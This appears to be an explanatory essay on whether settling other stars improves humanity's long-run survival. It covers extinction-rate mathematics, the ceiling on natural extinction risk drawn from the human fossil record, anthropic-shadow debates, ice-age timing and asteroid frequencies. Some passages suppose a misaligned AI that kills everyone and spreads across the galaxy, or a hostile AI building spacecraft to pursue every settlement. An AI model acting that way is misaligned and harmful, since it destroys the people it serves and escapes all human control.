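# Interstellar settlement, the technology it requires, and long-run existential risk

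## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Interstellar settlement means founding permanent, self-supporting communities around stars other than the Sun. Nobody has yet travelled much farther than the Moon, but interstellar settlement is a regular topic in discussions of human survival because Earth will not support life forever, and a species confined to one planet dies with it. There is also an opposite worry that the technology needed for settlement might destroy humanity long before an ice age or an asteroid could. That technology would have to be very powerful and might include advanced AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, including research and running an industry unsupervised.

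The case for going, and the main doubt about it, can be laid out as five claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. Earth will stop being habitable. The evidence is geological and astronomical: traces of past impacts, eruptions and glaciations, and models of the Sun, which brightens with age and leaves Earth roughly a billion years. The length of time that humans have already survived bears on whether some other natural hazard would strike first.
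2. Outliving Earth means living somewhere else. Astronomy again supplies most of the evidence, since the ageing Sun will alter every world that orbits it.
3. Living at other stars takes technology that nobody has. Here the evidence is engineering: design studies for starships, and trials of the systems that would keep a crew alive or let machines work alone.
4. Developing that technology brings new dangers. There is no record of past cases to count, so people rely on expert judgement and on historical and political argument.
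5. The net effect on humanity's chances is therefore uncertain. Mathematical models can set the dangers against each other, and the apparent absence of alien settlements in the sky offers an indirect check.

The Sun's future is standard astrophysics and far more certain than the danger of a machine that no one has yet built, which is a matter of informed opinion. The Sun alone is no reason to hurry, because the deadline it sets is hundreds of millions of years away, but the dangerous inventions could arrive within decades.

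### What counts as survival

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Besides extinction, one of the categories in his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) is permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach the highest feasible level of technology. Examples are a collapse without recovery and a stable world regime that permanently blocked further technical change. By this definition, giving up dangerous technology for ever would itself be an existential catastrophe, and it would end in extinction once Earth became uninhabitable. A long pause would not count as one, since Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with the time over which a spacefaring civilisation could grow.

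Bostrom takes his account of why the last survivors matter so much from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only killing everyone removes all later history. Bostrom roughly estimates that history at 10^16 lives or more, based on a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, without counting any settlement of space.

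Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its species, arguing that a biological category need not match what people have reason to value. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre where he worked, recommended the plainer phrase "extinction risk" for some purposes, since everyone understands it. Human extinction happens when the last human being dies, but humanity in Bostrom's sense would end only if no altered descendants, thinking machines or newly evolved intelligent species carried on.

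Suppose settlers adapt their bodies to another world so thoroughly that they can no longer have children with people on Earth. If the people on Earth later die out, *Homo sapiens* will be extinct, but humanity in Bostrom's sense might be doing well. Now suppose that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, kills everybody and spreads across the galaxy. Intelligence from Earth would be more widespread than ever, but few would call that survival. Such outcomes fit under "flawed realization" in Bostrom's scheme. His own example is a wealthy future in which machines with no conscious experience have replaced biological minds.

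Critics of space settlement sometimes ask which humanity it would save. *We the Living*, an essay in defence of settlement, dismisses this question, like most objections to the word "we", as a mixture of confusion and hypocrisy. The dismissal seems fair when the threat is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, but the question has more force when the survivors would be a few thousand chosen settlers, or software.

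### Natural and human-made, state and transition

Natural risk comes from hazards that human activity does not create, such as asteroids, eruptions, ice ages and stellar explosions, while human-made risk comes from hazards that it does, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Separating them is useful partly because the evidence about them differs. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so one is unlikely to wipe out the species in the next hundred, but they have no comparable record with the hazards they create. Bostrom concludes that human-made hazards make up the great majority of existential risk in the foreseeable future.

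Risks can also be divided into state risks and transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a civilisation stays in a given condition, such as living on one planet among asteroids or living with nuclear arsenals. Twice as many years in that condition mean roughly twice the exposure. A transition risk arises once, when a civilisation moves to a new technology, however long the move takes. The usual example is the first construction of advanced AI. Leaving a dangerous state sooner reduces the risk from it, but hurrying a transition may leave less time to make it safe.

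One invention can create both a transition risk and a state risk. Bostrom pictures research as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a discovery that is easy to use, enormously harmful and impossible to defend against. He argues that the atomic bomb might have been one if it had not required fissile material that is rare and expensive to make. Each draw is a transition, but once a dangerous ball is out, everyone has to live with it, and the risk becomes a state risk.

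### How a small yearly risk adds up

Let μ stand for the extinction rate, the probability of extinction per year. If μ stays the same from year to year, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving t years in a row is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself t times. For small μ this is almost exactly

P = e^(−μt)

where P is the probability of survival and e is about 2.718. Take a rate of one in a million per year, a round number chosen for illustration.

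| Time span | μt | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 million years | 1 | 37% |
| 10 million years | 10 | 0.0045% |

A government planning for this century could ignore such a risk, but over ten million years it leaves humanity about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. Ten million years is a hundredth of the time before the Sun would end humanity. For even odds of surviving that full billion years, μ would have to stay below about seven in ten billion per year. Unless the true rate is very low, or people find a way to lower it, something else will almost certainly end humanity first.

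The formula assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic over such long periods. If μ varies, the sum of the yearly rates replaces the product μt. If the rates fall fast enough that their sum over all future years is finite, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. This possibility matters for the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

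If the transition to a new technology has probability q of causing extinction, the probability of surviving for t years afterwards is (1 − q) × e^(−μt), where μ is the yearly extinction rate after the transition. Suppose that the technology for settling other stars carries a one-off extinction risk of 10% and then cuts the yearly rate tenfold, from one in a million to one in ten million. After a century, a civilisation that develops the technology has a 90% chance of being alive, compared with 99.99% for one that doesn't. After a million years, the chances are 81% and 37%. Developing the technology gives the better chance of survival only beyond about 117,000 years. Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about what to do, if one cares about the next few centuries and the other about the next million years.

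Humanity could also delay the transition, rather than make it now or never. At a state risk of one in a million per year, waiting a thousand years lowers the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worthwhile if the extra time reduces the transition risk from 10% to 9%. But if weapons and other human-made hazards raise the yearly risk to one in a thousand, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving the same wait. Much of the disagreement about haste is therefore about the size of the human-made state risk, and humanity's long survival of natural hazards provides little evidence about that.

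### The solar system and the stars

People who argue for "space settlement" as a means of survival may mean either of two very different projects. One would put colonies on the Moon, on Mars or in artificial habitats orbiting the Sun. The other would send people or machines to other stars. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is about 180,000 times farther. A Martian colony could exchange messages with Earth in minutes and receive supplies within a year or so. A colony at even the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth.

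Settling the solar system and settling beyond it also protect against different dangers. A colony on Mars could outlast an asteroid strike, a vast eruption or a nuclear war on Earth. But it would still orbit the same ageing Sun, and settling the solar system only postpones the need to leave. For most dangers of the next few thousand years, the solar system offers nearly all the protection that distance can give.

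Bostrom's protective claim is that once there are many self-sustaining colonies, no disaster confined to a single planet can eliminate all of humanity. The colonies must be self-sustaining because one that starves when the supply ships stop coming does not improve humanity's odds of survival. The claim also leaves out disasters that spread beyond one planet. Common-cause risk is the risk of a single event that destroys every settlement, however many there are, and a hostile AI able to build its own spacecraft could cause one. The National Space Society's *NSS Roadmap to Space Settlement Milestone 31*, a statement of the survival case from an American advocacy group, proposes isolated settlements designed specifically to survive, alongside general expansion. Isolation might help against an epidemic, but it would help less against an intelligent pursuer.

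### A short history of the survival argument

The fear of being confined to one planet is older than spaceflight to the Moon. Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary* quotes and responds to a leader in The Economist that finds this fear in the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's writing from the 1950s. Some histories start later, with Louis Halle's 1980 Foreign Affairs article "A Hopeful Future for Mankind". Halle, a former State Department official, argued that space colonies would keep humanity safe if nuclear war broke out on Earth.

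The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had made much the same case twelve years before in *We'd Better Cache Culture on Far Side of the Moon* (Lederberg, 1968), a column for The Washington Post. He called colonising the Moon and planets "the most economical insurance we know how to buy" for human culture through the next century. For a decade he had regarded astronauts as a frivolous distraction from the scientific study of the solar system, but the state of world politics changed his mind. He ruled out emigration as a cure for overpopulation, since those who stayed behind would always have cheaper ways to make room. He also proposed a miniature library on the far side of the Moon, which would cost less per page than publishing a book. He insisted that the main effort still had to go into rescuing Earth.

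In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill drew wide attention to plans for colonies in orbit, and the insurance argument came with them. The Avery Review's *Securing Adjustable Climate* recounts that another physicist, Gerald Feinberg, recommended such colonies as insurance against "nuclear devastation or catastrophic pollution effects". Feinberg also expected them to become independent and to shelter dissidents. In 2001 Stephen Hawking told The Daily Telegraph that he did not expect humanity to last another thousand years unless it spread into space. He worried more about genetic engineering in small laboratories than about nuclear weapons. So for most of its history the argument has mainly been a response to human-made danger, and the孤 proposed refuge has been near Earth.

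Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, states the argument more generally. His 2017 paper *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* describes two possible futures, in which people either stay on Earth until some eventual extinction event or become a species living on many planets. Musk did not predict that extinction was imminent. The Economist's leader called his fear misplaced and objected that making Earth expendable is a poor reason to settle other planets. Lederberg treated a colony as insurance for an Earth that people still mean to look after, so the objection does not apply to his version, though it does bear on how much to spend on that insurance.

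By 2026 the argument had appeared in a prospectus for investors, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which promises "species-level redundancy" and says the company does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes another line, in which the company calls a single planetary home a "single point of failure". According to Condon (2026), in *We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs*, part of Musk's pay depends on a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people. SpaceX's mission statement mentions the stars, but its building plans are for a base on the Moon and cities on other planets.

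SpaceX also ties the project to AI, which it expects to speed up space exploration and believes makes the mission more urgent. When the company argues that the project would help humanity survive, it names the depletion of Earth's resources and the instability that might follow as the harm from AI it wants to avert, and does not mention loss of control over AI. In 2025 it made $12.7 billion of capital investments in its AI business, which builds the Grok models, and $3.8 billion in its rocket business.

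## What humanity's survival so far says about natural extinction

Nobody can measure the human extinction rate by counting past cases, because there are none. One alternative is to estimate the extinction rate from each known natural hazard and add up the results, but this could miss hazards nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used how long humans have already survived. Humans have lived with all natural hazards, known and unknown, for at least 200,000 years, which would have been extremely unlikely if the extinction rate were very high.

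### Calculating the ceiling

The calculation starts from the survival formula for a constant extinction rate, e^(−μt). Fossil studies suggest that a constant rate is a fair approximation for many groups of species. Here t is known and μ is not, so the expression becomes a likelihood function, a way of scoring each possible rate against the evidence:

L(μ) = e^(−μt)

The likelihood of a rate is the probability that humans would have lasted at least t years if that rate were the true one.

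If the risk of extinction had been constant at about 1 in 14,500 per year, humans would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of the anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia.

e^(−μ × 200,000) = 1/1,000,000

Taking natural logarithms gives μ × 200,000 = 13.8, so μ = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call it almost guaranteed that the true rate is lower. Using a one-in-ten chance instead replaces 13.8 with 2.3 and lowers the upper limit to 1 in 87,000 per year. They consider it likely, but not certain, that the true rate is below that.

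A likelihood of one in a million measures how strongly the evidence counts against a rate, not the probability that the rate is true. If the yearly rate were one in a hundred million, humans would almost certainly have survived 200,000 years, so someone who began by thinking that rate and 1 in 14,000 equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about a million to one. The evidence for the 1 in 87,000 ceiling is only ten to one, which a strong prior belief in high rates could outweigh.

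The ceiling also depends on when the record starts.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Ceiling at one chance in ten | Ceiling at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

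The figure of 1 in 870,000 may be too low for humanity today because it is based on the two-million-year survival of a whole line of descent. Several species within that line died out, including *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*. A disaster that destroyed one human species while a related one lived on would not have shortened the record. Only one human species is left, so the same disaster today would end the line. The ceilings based on *Homo sapiens* alone avoid this problem.

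If the extinction rate was not constant, the same calculation still gives an upper limit on its average over the period. If clothing, farming and medicine have made people safer since, the present rate is lower than the past one and the limit still holds. It fails only if natural hazards have become more dangerous to humans than they used to be.

### The survivorship objection

Only species that have survived can do this calculation. Suppose a thousand planets each have a species like ours and a high extinction rate. Nearly all of these species die out early. If science takes a long time to develop, the few that last long enough to develop it will all have long histories of survival, and they may all wrongly conclude that their planets are safe.

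To test how much this could distort the result, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that a species must reach "observerhood", the ability to collect and analyse data about its own past, before it can estimate anything. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate on the condition that observerhood came before extinction. They tried four models of how long it takes:

- a single chance event, equally likely in every year, such as a mutation that made language possible;
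- a single event that grows more likely with time, perhaps because the population is growing;
- several chance events that must happen in order, such as successive advances in tools and culture;
- a fixed waiting time, with no element of chance.

If the existence of observers depends on a single chance event that takes 20,000 years on average, the strict ceiling rises from 6.9 to 7.3 extinctions per 100,000 years. Even if the event would normally take billions of years, the adjusted likelihood only approaches (1 + μt) × e^(−μt). The strict ceiling then rises to about 1 in 12,000 per year, and the looser one rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000.

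The effect is small because, in a dangerous world, species that develop slowly usually go extinct before they become observers. Suppose extinction typically comes after a thousand years, while observerhood would typically take a million. A few species will become observers in time by luck, but they will do so after about a thousand years on average, so their scientists will find a past about that long. A past of 200,000 years would still be very surprising. If observerhood requires two steps in sequence, or if the rate of reaching it climbs steadily, the typical past grows to only about 2,000 years.

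This reasoning requires that science could have come early. Adding more steps, or making the rate climb more steeply, squeezes the possible dates together until the waiting time is almost fixed. If it is exactly fixed, at τ years, the adjusted likelihood is

L*(μ) = e^(−μ(t − τ))

and only the years since observerhood count as evidence. With τ at 195,000 years, the useful record is 5,000 years long and the strict ceiling weakens to about 1 in 360 per year. With τ at 200,000, every extinction rate fits the record equally well and the method fails completely.

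Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed waiting time as implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year and science always took 200,000 years to develop, a species would have less than one chance in 200 million of surviving long enough to develop it. Anyone who accepts odds that long should also allow for the chance that science develops early, and it would take great confidence to put that chance below one in 200 million. The models with many steps face a similar difficulty. For a 200,000-year past to be typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of developing science in the first 10,000 years would have to be below one in a trillion.

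They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but that some African communities had them as early as 164,000 years ago. So cultural change could happen more than 100,000 years earlier in one place than in another, though art is a long way from science. Civilisation, by contrast, appeared only in about the last 10,000 years, and Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that the favourable climate of this period may have been crucial to its rise. If so, climate partly determined when science arose, and a nearly fixed waiting time is more plausible than the 2019 argument implies. But humans had lived through an earlier warm period, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when civilisation might have begun but did not.

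### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised the survivorship objection before the 2019 calculation, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which considered cosmic disasters that could destroy whole planets. To avoid the bias, they used evidence of when Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck, but Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred, with 95% confidence, that such disasters happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years.

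Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the problem its name. The shadow is the set of past disasters that nobody could find evidence of, because nobody would be alive to look. They imagine a giant eruption with probability P of happening in a given period and probability Q that humanity survives it. If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the probability that an eruption happened, given that people are still here, is

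PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times as large. As Q falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit. They conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that anyone should correct the historical record by a factor of 5.5. Suppose that people look back over n periods and find k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of that history is proportional to

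P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The factor Q^k, the chance of surviving every eruption, does not contain P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency.

He uses the analogy of a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, and whose dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. If the dog never barks, there were probably fewer heads than usual. But once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Survival likewise affects the estimate in two opposite ways. It suggests that eruptions are rare, but it also means that the observed frequency is probably lower than the true one. These effects cancel, and the factor of 5.5 comes from counting only the second.

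An obvious objection is that the man with the coin exists however it lands, whereas people on Earth exist only because no eruption was fatal. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, a Martian whom Earth's volcanoes cannot harm. Jill could have watched life on Earth end, so her own survival doesn't bias the record she sees, and she can take it at face value. If Jack, on Earth, learns everything Jill knows, the only remaining difference between them is who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes. It would be very strange if they pooled all their knowledge and still had to disagree about the chance of an eruption.

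Thomas finds the same mistake in the adjusted likelihoods of the 2019 paper. They take it as given that observers appeared before extinction, and ask what the length of the record adds. But the appearance of observers is itself evidence against a high extinction rate, especially if it takes a long time. The full evidence is that humans have lasted t years and became observers within that time, and its likelihood is

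L**(μ) = F(t) × e^(−μt)

where F(t) is the probability that a species becomes an observer within t years if it survives that long. F(t) is the same for every extinction rate, so it drops out of any comparison between rates. The original ceilings then return unchanged, even with a fixed waiting time.

Thomas's argument assumes that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when an event affects how many observers there will be. He expects others to dispute this. Philosophers and scientists still disagree about what anyone can infer from their own existence, and Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) recently proposed another framework for it in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. The disagreement makes little difference to the ceilings on natural extinction risk, which stand as calculated if Thomas is right. If he is wrong, they move by less than a factor of two when science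 depended on a single chance event, and they fail only if science was almost bound to arrive when it did.

### Other species and past mass extinctions

Other species provide a check that is much less vulnerable to the survivorship objection, since people could be here to study the fossils whether or not a particular antelope species had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates for mammals that range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The highest is equivalent to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 per species. For hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. Mass extinctions are much rarer. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years. Counting lesser ones, there have been 18, or about one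 every 30 million years.

All these rates are well below the ceilings of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000, as are the known frequencies of asteroid impacts and eruptions large enough to threaten extinction. However, the highest mammal estimate exceeds the ceiling of 1 in 870,000, which is drawn from the whole genus. A median lifespan of 620,000 years also implies a yearly risk close to that ceiling, about 1 in 890,000, if the rate is constant. The genus figure therefore looks more like a reasonable guess at the risk to a typical human-like species than a generous upper limit. *Homo sapiens* may be safer, since it is numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. Some of the earlier extinctions may also not have been natural, as modern humans probably helped drive other human species to extinction.

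If humanity had survived mainly by luck, we should find signs of narrow escapes. The best candidate is the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, which Ćirković and colleagues thought might have cut the human population to around a thousand. Later evidence suggests the effect was milder. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most of the great apes show no population crash at the time.

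### Foragers and modern civilisation

Humans were foragers for almost all of the 200,000-year record. Baum, who studies global catastrophes, objects to using it as evidence about the modern world. The harm a disaster does depends on the hazard, on who is exposed to it and on how vulnerable they are. Asteroids and volcanoes have probably changed little in 200,000 years, but people now live very differently. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the kind that runs on electricity and worldwide trade is far younger.

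Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems. Storms like it would not have harmed foragers, however often they came, but one today could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum also counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space struck the atmosphere or the ground and prompted some military reaction. Disease may have become more dangerous too. A pathogen that would once have killed only one isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread around the world.

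Modern conditions also provide protection. Far more people now live across far more of the planet, and they have medicine and telescopes that can spot an approaching asteroid. Baum acknowledges this and accepts that, given humanity's long record of survival, a natural hazard that no human could survive is unlikely to be frequent. The only known hazard this deadly is a nearby stellar explosion, which is extremely rare.

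His view of extinction is closer to that of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues than his criticism suggests. They apply their ceiling only to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they mention an asteroid strike that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack and a disease that modern travel spreads. Their method can still show how much modern conditions would have to increase a risk. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern life must have multiplied the original risk at least 14 times, or 870 times by the tightest ceiling, so nearly all of the danger would come from the way people live now.

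The distinction between natural and human-made risk helps in choosing a remedy, although Baum would rather drop it because almost every disaster involves both. If the danger comes from fragile power grids or early-warning systems prone to false alarms, people can fix these without leaving Earth, and a colony that depended on similar equipment might have the same weaknesses.

A larger disagreement concerns disasters that destroy civilisation but leave survivors. Volcanoes, asteroids and pandemics can all presumably cause collapse more often than extinction, and the survival record puts no direct upper limit on how often. How much this matters depends on whether the survivors would recover. Baum expresses this as a weight w, the expected long-term loss from a collapse divided by the expected long-term loss from extinction. The weight is close to zero if survivors always rebuild fully and soon,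 and close to one if they never rebuild. Suppose, for illustration, that natural hazards cause extinction once in a million years and collapse once in a thousand. Even if w were only 0.01, collapse would account for ten times as much expected loss as extinction.

Nobody knows the value of w, because no advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed. Bostrom has argued that survivors would very probably recover in most cases, while a more detailed study to which Baum contributed was less optimistic. Baum mentions that recovery might keep failing if severe solar storms came every few centuries and each brought down an electrical civilisation before it spread beyond its planet.

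The foragers' record does have some bearing on the aftermath, because people who had lost their cities and machines would live somewhat as their ancestors did. At a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 87,000, a population has an 89% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, which is about as long as civilisation has existed. That would give survivors plenty of time to rebuild. However, they might start out few and scattered, without their ancestors' skills, on land that the disaster had damaged. The first foragers also took some 190,000 years to develop civilisation, so survivors might not rebuild it even if they lasted another 10,000.

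The ceiling is most useful over short periods. Constant natural hazards have at most about a 0.7% chance of ending the species in the next century by the strictest standard, and the chance is probably no more than about 0.1%. The record of human-made hazards is too short to set a similar ceiling. Baum uses a simple formula for events that have never happened. It gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 600,000 based on 200,000 years of survival, but 1 in 230 based on the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his paper. Much of that difference comes from the lengths of the two records, so it does not show that nuclear weapons are thousands of times more dangerous than nature. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risk is probably greater, but they say this judgement relies far more on speculation.

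The upper limit on the natural extinction rate is little reassurance over very long periods. Even the tightest figure, 1 in 870,000 per year, is slightly higher than one in a million, a rate at which humanity would have almost no chance of lasting ten million years. For an even chance of lasting as long as the Sun allows, the rate would have to be more than 1,600 times lower than 1 in 870,000. The true rate may well be that low, but two million years of survival is far too short a record to show it.

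## What the geological and astronomical record says about ice ages, asteroids and the Sun

The human record is too short to show how often rare disasters strike, but rocks and craters go back much further, and astronomers can calculate the Sun's future. Researchers can also use this evidence to ask how little technology would be enough to survive each hazard.

### How orbital cycles pace the ice ages

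For the past 2.6 million years, Earth's climate has alternated between long cold periods, called glacials, and shorter warm ones, called interglacials. The present interglacial began about 12,000 years ago. Three slow changes in Earth's motion set the rhythm:

- Eccentricity, the amount by which the orbit departs from a circle, rises and falls over about 100,000 years.
- Obliquity, the tilt of Earth's axis, varies over about 41,000 years.
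- Precession, a wobble of the axis, changes the season in which Earth is closest to the Sun, over about 21,000 years.

Together these cycles strengthen or weaken summer sunlight in the far north. When this sunlight is weak, some snow lasts until the next winter and gradually turns to ice. Ice reflects more sunlight than bare ground, so the region cools further and the ice spreads.

Scientists have long argued about which orbital cycle ends an ice age, partly because they cannot date the thaws precisely enough. Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity, and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100-kyr glacial cycles*, looked at the shape of each thaw instead. They used oxygen isotopes in the shells of tiny seabed organisms, which roughly track the amount of ice on land. Depending on the record, the gap between the peaks of precession and tilt accounted for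 74% to 88% of the variation in the time from the fastest melting to the warmest point.

In one analysis, precession mainly starts the thaw, while the tilt of Earth's axis mainly controls when the warm period peaks and when ice returns. The proposed reason is that new ice sheets form north of about 70°, where tilt has the larger effect on summer sunlight, while fully grown ones reach south of 55°, where precession has the larger effect.

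Researchers derived a rule for the past 900,000 years in which an ice age ends at the first precession peak that begins while Earth's tilt is increasing, or about to increase, after the orbit has been at its most circular.

### When the next ice age would begin

Barker and colleagues estimate that, without human emissions, ice would spread fastest about 7,700 years from now, give or take 3,400 years, and the following warm period would begin in about 66,000 years. Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues simulated the next 200,000 years in *Timing of a future glaciation in view of anthropogenic climate change* (2025) and found that glaciation would naturally start much later, about 50,000 years from now.

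Their forecast uses a threshold that Talento, Willeit and Ganopolski (2024), in *New estimation of critical insolation–CO2 relationship for triggering glacial inception*, derived from a climate model. They took 19 orbital arrangements from the past 400,000 years. For each, they started with 500 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide and lowered it in steps of 5 ppm until large ice sheets grew. The results fit the formula

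C = 280 × e^((465 − S)/75)

where S is the peak summer sunlight at 65° north, in watts per square metre, and C is the carbon dioxide level in ppm below which an ice age can begin. Weaker sunlight raises C. With today's orbit, C is about 235 ppm. The air held about 280 ppm before industrialisation and now holds more than 420.

The two forecasts differ mainly over the importance of tilt. Earth's orbit is now nearly circular, which weakens the effects of precession, so summer sunlight at 65° north will not fall very far for a long time. Barker and colleagues object that this measure mostly reflects precession, whereas ice sheets start farther north, where tilt has more influence. Talento and colleagues found that this measure alone works well overall, although its largest error came at a time of very high tilt.

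Barker and colleagues extrapolate from about ten past cycles, without treating carbon dioxide as a separate cause. Kaufhold and colleagues include it in their simulation, but the result depends on an uncertain assumption about volcanoes, which add carbon to the air over long periods while the weathering of rock removes it. They assume that the two processes balance over a whole glacial cycle, so carbon dioxide slowly falls during a warm period like the present one. If the two had instead been in balance just before industrialisation, the natural start of the next ice age would move to about 126,000 years from now.

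Emissions can delay the start further:

| Total human carbon emissions | Start of the next ice age in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | About 50,000 years from now |
| 500 billion tonnes, roughly the total so far | About 50,000 years |
| 1,000 billion tonnes | About 100,000 years |
| 2,000 to 5,000 billion tonnes | About 170,000 years |

Humanity would have emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon by about 2070 on an intermediate path and by about 2050 on a high one. The largest total in the table roughly equals the highest estimate of the carbon in the world's fossil fuel reserves. Some earlier models delayed the next ice age by up to 500,000 years, partly because the modellers assumed that volcanoes and weathering were already in balance before industrialisation. Barker and colleagues agree that a new ice age is very unlikely while carbon dioxide stays above its pre-industrial level.

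### Living through an ice age

Around 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, ice covered most of Canada and Scandinavia and the sea was about 120 metres lower than today. People without farms or metal tools lived through it in Africa, Asia, Europe and Australia. A new ice age would be a much greater problem for a civilisation of eight billion people that depends on harvests, but ice sheets take thousands of years to grow, which would leave time to move farms and cities.

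A civilisation could also prevent the ice from returning, much more easily than it could build a starship. By the formula above, the highest carbon dioxide threshold in the next 200,000 years is about 325 ppm, well below today's level. Raising carbon dioxide from 280 ppm to 325 ppm would take a few decades of emissions at the present rate, and more would have to be added later as rock and ocean absorbed the gas.

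Researchers dispute whether a cold climate ever brought human ancestors close to extinction. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They inferred that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed that small for about 117,000 years. Cold periods were becoming longer and harsher at about that time. Their program, FitCoal, infers population history from the number of mutations found in exactly one sampled genome, in exactly two, and so on. A population crash changes these counts, but quite different histories can produce nearly identical counts.

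Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested FitCoal on an invented population that had declined only mildly. The program reported a severe crash, while two other methods roughly recovered the true history. Deng and colleagues also found it odd that the 2023 analysis detected a crash in African populations but not in others, because the ancestors of these groups separated less than 100,000 years ago and a much earlier crash should have affected them all. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than one without it.

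The original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They used ten billion simulations to show that FitCoal calculates the expected counts more accurately than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their invented history. FitCoal also recovered a severe crash from simulated data when mushi did not. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations. This answers one objection, but the main complaint was about false alarms, and a program that detects real crashes may still report crashes that never happened.

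The crash model may also be wrong because it treats human ancestors as a single population that mixed freely. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* fits modern genomes much better with two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 290,000 years ago. Such a division can look like a change in population size. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer, a specialist in human origins, points out that a severe worldwide disaster should have left more of a gap in the fossil record. If the crash did happen, our ancestors came very close to extinction, but a tiny population also survived for more than 100,000 years without modern technology.

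### Asteroids and comets

Small asteroids hit Earth far more often than large ones. The intervals below are rounded averages, and the true values could easily be half as long or twice as long.

| Diameter | Average interval | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 50 to 100 years | An explosion in the air that breaks windows, as at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 |
| 50 metres | 1,000 years | Destruction of an area the size of a large city |
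| 140 metres | 20,000 years | Devastation of a region |
| 1 kilometre | 500,000 years | Dust in the upper air and failed harvests worldwide |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years or more | Mass extinction |

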